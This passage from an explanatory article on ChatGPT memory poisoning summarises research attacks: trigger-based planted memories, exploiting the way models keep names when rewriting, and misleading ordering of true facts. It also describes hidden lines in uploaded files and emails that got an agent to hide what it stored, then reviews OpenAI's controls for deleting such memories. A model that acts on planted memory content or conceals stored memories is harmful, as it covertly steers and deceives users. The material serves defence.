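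A shop's name may also survive rewriting particularly well. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on memory systems that select and rephrase what they store. Earlier attacks often failed on such systems because the software dropped or reworded the planted text. The new attack exploits language models' tendency to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a passage, and it reached success rates of up to 95%. Its planted memories stayed dormant until a later message contained a particular trigger. An advertiser wouldn't need a trigger, but the finding about names still applies.

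Storing more memories helps but does not solve the problem either. A different paper also called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with histories of 50, 200 and 500 records. Going from 50 to 500 records lowered the rate of corrupted answers by 11 to 25 percentage points, but at 500 records the planted material still corrupted 39% to 44% of answers. One method of searching the records brought the rate down to about 21%. The amount ChatGPT has stored about long-standing users may therefore give them some protection, but not enough to rely on.

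### When every item is true

A profile built from many chats can be wrong even if nobody plants a false statement. Building one involves choosing which experiences to keep and in what order to merge them, and both choices affect the result. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers first found questions that a model answered well both without memory and with a normally formed memory. They then changed one part of how the memory was formed and asked again. In one version, they kept a misleading selection of genuine experiences. In another, they kept the same experiences but merged them in an order designed to mislead. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.6 Luna switched to the bad answer in 68.3% of cases after the misleading selection and 74.5% after the misleading order.

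An outsider normally can't choose what OpenAI's process keeps or the order in which it works. The researchers set these conditions directly, and random orders did much less harm than the designed one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, good answers survived in 77.5% of cases under random orders and 42.1% under the designed order. But someone who can email a user controls how many of their messages arrive and when. If newer or repeated information counts for more, a series of accurate but one-sided messages might shift the user's profile the way the sender wants.

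Pan and colleagues also tested cases where the memory applied a true experience too widely. In ChatGPT, this might happen if the woman once asked for gentle exercises for her mother and the profile recorded gentle exercise as her own preference. After forming such a memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 99.4% of questions within the original context but only 26.7% outside it.

These cases contain no hostile text for a filter to detect. A keyword filter did not change the success rate of any of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best defence against misleading order cut that attack's success rate from 56.8% to 21.4%, but slightly worsened the result for misleading selection. To protect a background profile, a company would have to test how the profile forms as well as scan what goes into it.

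### Returning to saved memories

Some users can return to the older system by opening the memory settings and choosing "Saved memories", which OpenAI now calls the legacy experience. They can switch back to improved memory later. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, one user objects that ChatGPT may treat a fact as stale and revise or drop it without notice, and that users cannot pin a memory as permanent. The lack of a pin also matters for security, because the woman could not protect her true age from later revisions.

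The legacy experience lists memories separately, so users can spot a planted one more easily than in a paragraph about their hobbies. But in the simulations, the model's own memory tool was easier to poison than a separate memory manager, so switching back may make poisoning more likely, even if it is easier to notice.

Switching to the legacy experience may not stop ChatGPT from using past chats either. Some accounts have a separate setting called "Reference chat history", and OpenAI does not say that switching turns it off. Users who want ChatGPT to rely only on the list may need to turn that setting off themselves. OpenAI then schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves remain, including any that contain hostile text. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats if a user turns memory off and then on again.

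OpenAI leaves improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in ChatGPT Enterprise with Regulated Workspace, but administrators can enable it. OpenAI says the feature is off because it isn't covered by the company's business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires when a company handles patient data for a healthcare provider. Staff should therefore not enter patients' health information while using it.

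The rule probably also reduces the risk of poisoning, because the background process does not build a profile from staff members' chats by default. But the rule applies only to improved memory, which OpenAI distinguishes from memory in general and from saved memories. If a hospital leaves saved memories on, a malicious document could still plant one. If an administrator enables improved memory, members can still use project-only memory to limit how far the effects of a poisoned chat spread.

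## Reviewing and deleting remembered information

A false statement can get into any version of ChatGPT's memory, and the user then has to notice it, work out where it came from and delete it. In 2024, deleting a planted memory was easy, but noticing it took luck and tracing it was mostly guesswork. By late 2026, ChatGPT showed users more of the information it was drawing on, but the same false statement could be stored in half a dozen places.

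### A notice after the write

By May 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice when it updated its memory, the first sign of a change that users could see without looking for it. OpenAI said that September that hovering over the notice brought up a "Manage memories" link to the full list, where users could delete anything they didn't want.

ChatGPT shows the "Memory updated" notice after it has saved a memory, and it doesn't ask the user to approve the memory first. If the woman uploads the running guide with the planted claim about a supplement shop, the claim is already among her saved memories when the notice appears. If she overlooks the notice, the claim stays there. She could also misread the notice. If she mentioned in the same message that she runs on Tuesdays, she would probably assume ChatGPT had saved that.

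Tracing a memory to its source was even harder. In its original announcement, OpenAI wrote that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". A user who found a strange entry a month later had to guess which chat, and which document in that chat, had produced it.

OpenAI does not appear to have added a confirmation step before ChatGPT saves a memory. Rehberger wrote in December 2024 that the company had decided against one. OpenAI's October 2026 help page on memory explains how to correct and delete what ChatGPT already remembers, but doesn't mention asking users for approval before saving it. OpenAI's release notes from June to October 2026 don't announce a confirmation step either, and the 4 June entry says that memories "are now updated automatically", which suggests that users aren't asked first.

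Two weeks after that entry, OpenAI gave users this kind of choice for connected apps. They could have ChatGPT always ask before using an app, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes. This was the control Rehberger wanted, and it let users decide how many interruptions to accept, but OpenAI did not extend it to memory.

### Search, priorities and earlier versions

By late 2025, the list of saved memories had become easier to manage. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, ChatGPT ranked the entries automatically, treating some as "top of mind" and showing the rest in grey. Users could raise or lower the priority of any entry, or turn off automatic management. They could also search the list and restore earlier versions by date.

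Search helps a user who already suspects something. The woman could find the entry in seconds by typing the shop's name, but only if she had a reason to look for it. Lowering an entry's priority is a poor remedy for poisoning, because the entry stays in storage and could presumably become prominent again.

Version history was the more important addition for security, although OpenAI didn't present it that way. In 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could erase all of a user's memories. Victims had to rebuild the list by hand at the time, but with version history they could restore it from the day before. Restoring an earlier version would also remove dozens of false memories that a document had added at once, assuming that it replaces the whole current list. But the user would lose any genuine memories saved since that date.

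To use it this way, the user has to know roughly when the poisoning happened. A version from the day after the woman uploaded the running guide would still contain the supplement shop. Restoring an old version could also bring back a planted entry she had since deleted.

Version history also covered only saved memories, not the insights that ChatGPT gathered from past chats. As of October 2026, OpenAI still lists search, sorting, automatic prioritisation and version history as controls for saved memories, depending on the plan and platform, but it lists no version history for the memory summary. ChatGPT keeps rewriting its automatic memory, so a record of earlier versions would arguably be more useful there than for saved memories, which change one entry at a time.

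### What the memory summary leaves out

OpenAI released the memory summary with automatic memory on 4 June 2026. It was the first page where users could review what ChatGPT had put together from their chats. Users can type a correction into a box at the bottom, or highlight a passage and correct it there. OpenAI says in its announcement that users can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

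OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A trusted supplement shop could easily count as less relevant than the woman's job or her running. Finding nothing wrong in the summary is therefore weak evidence that nothing has been planted in her memory.

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail about what it remembers. This is worth trying but is a weak check. Rehberger found in 2025 that the model sometimes invented entries when describing its own memory. An attacker could also plant an instruction not to mention a particular memory. Emails in the OpenClaw tests similarly got an agent not to disclose what it had stored.

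Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* concluded that the new record was harder to audit than the old list. Deleting a wrong fact that the user once stated takes seconds, but a wrong assumption that ChatGPT made by itself is much harder to see and can shape every later answer. The article was about ordinary errors, but the point applies at least as much to poisoning, since the user never made the false statement and has no reason to look for it.

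### Users' complaints, and the reply

Some users had come to rely on the old list. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune objected that an automatically generated summary can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities. Another user in the thread had saved working rules, such as how ChatGPT should revise drafts, and could no longer tell what ChatGPT knew, what it was inferring and why it answered as it did. A third, who called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard", feared that a detailed record of their health would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medication.

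Some users asked for ways to pin a memory so that ChatGPT couldn't rewrite it, version history, and separate controls for saved memories and information from past chats. None of them mentioned attacks, but these features would also help against memory poisoning.

Someone signing as "Mark G.", apparently a member of OpenAI's support staff, replied that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories". He described saved memories as controlled by the user and the summary as an automatic overview of past context. After more complaints, he wrote that he had passed the feedback on to the team.

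This is hard to reconcile with the release notes, which call saved memories a "legacy" system that users can "revert to", as if the two were alternatives. One user in the thread asked whether "legacy" meant that OpenAI planned to phase saved memories out, but nobody who replied addressed the question. The help page fits the reply somewhat better, because it lists saved memories as a source that memory can draw on and as a place to check when deleting something. Probably the summary page doesn't replace the stored entries, but automatic memory does replace the list of saved memories as the main way ChatGPT learns about a user, and most of the complaints were about that change.

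Custom instructions, which users write themselves, can partly substitute for pinning. On 15 July 2026, OpenAI raised their limit from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans. The woman could put her age there, but she couldn't rule out every false preference that somebody might plant, since she would have to think of each one in advance.

### Sources under a reply

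The summary describes what ChatGPT remembers in general. Users can see what influenced a particular answer in the Sources that may appear below it. OpenAI introduced this display as "memory sources" on 5 May 2026, along with a new default model that drew more on past chats, files and Gmail. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) described the display as showing "some of the context" behind an answer.

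Sources are probably the most useful change for someone trying to trace a poisoned memory. A source can be a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. Depending on the type, the user can open the item, correct or delete a saved memory, delete the chat, or mark the source as relevant or not relevant. In 2024, a user who got an odd recommendation had to read through the whole memory list to look for the cause.

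But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. If the woman asks about magnesium tablets and ChatGPT recommends the shop from the planted memory, Sources might list that memory, only the chat about her training plan, or nothing. Even a complete list might not reveal the attack, because a saved memory that she trusts the shop doesn't show that the claim came from a hidden line in a running guide.

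A user has to be suspicious enough to check a response's Sources, and a shop recommendation may not seem suspicious. If the user shares a link to the conversation with a more technical friend, the friend won't see the Sources, because OpenAI leaves them out of shared chats.

Since 25 September 2026, users have been able to open a security history of sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings, such as an added passkey, with times and device details. As OpenAI describes it, this log does not include changes to memory, so users have no comparable record of a document changing what ChatGPT remembers about them.

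### An option that hides the symptom

The summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option. According to OpenAI, selecting it reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the chat, file, email or other source it came from.

The "Don't mention this again" option suits a user who is tired of hearing about a cancelled holiday, but it may do harm if the memory was planted. Suppose the woman sees the supplement shop in her summary, thinks ChatGPT has misunderstood her and selects the option. ChatGPT might stop naming the shop but still steer her towards its products. She would then be less likely to see the shop recommended, which was the only visible sign that something was wrong.

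"Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI added on 12 June, deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off, but does not delete past chats. If the woman later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including the one with the running guide.

### Deleting a planted preference, place by place

Readers can infer from the October 2026 help page what a full clean-up would involve. Suppose the woman received the running guide as an attachment in a Gmail account she has connected to ChatGPT. She uploaded it in a regular chat and asked for a training plan. ChatGPT saved the claim about the supplement shop, and the guide went into Library. Six weeks later, ChatGPT recommends the shop. She opens the Sources and finds a saved memory she doesn't recognise.

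The claim may not have reached every place in the table, but she can't easily rule any of them out.

| Place | What she can do | What may remain if she stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Delete or correct the statement about the shop | The saved memory and every original source |
| Saved memories | Delete the entry | Mentions of the shop in past chats |
| Chat where she uploaded the guide | Delete the chat, even if she has archived it | The saved memory, which ChatGPT stores separately |
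| Later chats where ChatGPT recommended the shop | Delete them too | The guide and the email |
| Library | Delete the guide | The chats that discuss it |
| Gmail | Delete the email, or disconnect the app | Past chats that already used the email |

OpenAI tells users to delete a saved memory together with the chat where they first shared the information. That advice suits someone who regrets telling ChatGPT something, but the woman never told it about the shop, so she has to work out which chat the memory came from. Since 14 July 2026 she has been able to search chats, projects, images and documents in one place, so she should be able to find the guide if she roughly remembers its name. Searching for the shop's name might find the later recommendations but miss the text hidden in the file.

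The order probably matters, because if she corrects the summary first and leaves the chat in place, the background process might read the chat again and restore the claim. OpenAI warns of something like this only for users who turn memory off and on, but the process would still have access to the same material until she deletes it. It seems safer to delete the chats, the file and the email first, then the saved memory, and the statement in the summary last. It would also help her to check the summary again some days later, because OpenAI says deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect.

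Before any of this, she might want to save a copy of the guide outside ChatGPT, because deleting the chat and the file also destroys most of the evidence of what happened.

When a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI says that deleting a memory prevents ChatGPT from using it for personalisation, so the log should not affect the answers the user gets. The log might help OpenAI investigate a memory poisoning attack if the user reports it within that time.

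The other period applies to deleting information from past chats after a user turns off chat-history reference. That deletion would not remove the saved memory about the shop. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off chat-history reference. Neither period limits how long a saved memory lasts if she never finds it.

Removing one false sentence about a shop this way takes a lot of work. In Atlas, deleting browsing history also deleted the browser memories based on it. If ChatGPT's memories were similarly linked to their sources, deleting the guide could remove everything derived from it. Opening the guide in an unpersonalised temporary chat would have been much easier, but she would have had to distrust it beforehand.

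### What workplace administrators can control

An employer can turn memory off entirely. OpenAI promised Enterprise owners this option in February 2024, before their plan had memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, owners of Business workspaces can control whether memory and personalisation are available to their members. Members can also turn memory off for themselves.

Memories belong to individual accounts, and members can't transfer them to each other, so a memory planted in one employee's account doesn't spread to colleagues through memory itself. The Business FAQ doesn't describe any way for an owner to read or correct a member's memories, so an administrator who discovers a malicious document may have to ask each person who opened it to check their own account.

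Merging accounts is a less obvious risk. When someone joins a Business workspace by invitation and chooses to merge their personal account, all their conversations and memories move with them, and ChatGPT keeps using those memories at work. OpenAI can't reverse the merge. In the woman's case, her employer's ChatGPT would recommend a supplement shop, which would be mostly embarrassing. A memory like the one in ZombieAgent, planted months earlier on a home computer, would be more serious. OpenAI does not mention any check for planted memories during a merge. Users who decline to merge keep their personal memories separate.

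Enterprise and Edu workspaces with a verified domain can require users to migrate or deactivate their personal workspace. Since 23 October 2026, OpenAI has given these users seven days to prepare, and suggests exporting a copy of their conversations. This would also be a good time to review saved memories and delete suspicious chats, although OpenAI doesn't suggest it.

Memories in a Business workspace remain if the company misses a payment or cancels its subscription, and members get them back when an owner reactivates the workspace. Permanently deleting the workspace removes the memories and every conversation, and nobody can recover the data afterwards.

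If an employee on an Enterprise or Edu plan reports a strange memory, administrators could use the conversation logs in OpenAI's Compliance Platform to find out who else discussed the hostile file. The logs are less likely to show why automatic memory changed something in the background, since that change isn't part of any conversation.

A log of memory writes would fill this gap. In its release notes for September and October 2026, OpenAI mentions audit logs for changes to Codex policies and configuration, but not for changes to what ChatGPT remembers about a member. The Compliance Platform may still record memory changes, but an administrator would need to ask OpenAI to find out.

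Administrators can also limit what reaches ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI gave some Enterprise workspaces new content controls for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook. The Outlook controls can exclude emails by sensitivity label, a tag that organisations put on confidential messages. They can keep confidential emails from ChatGPT, but would normally miss a stranger's email with a poisoned running guide attached, because it would arrive without a label.
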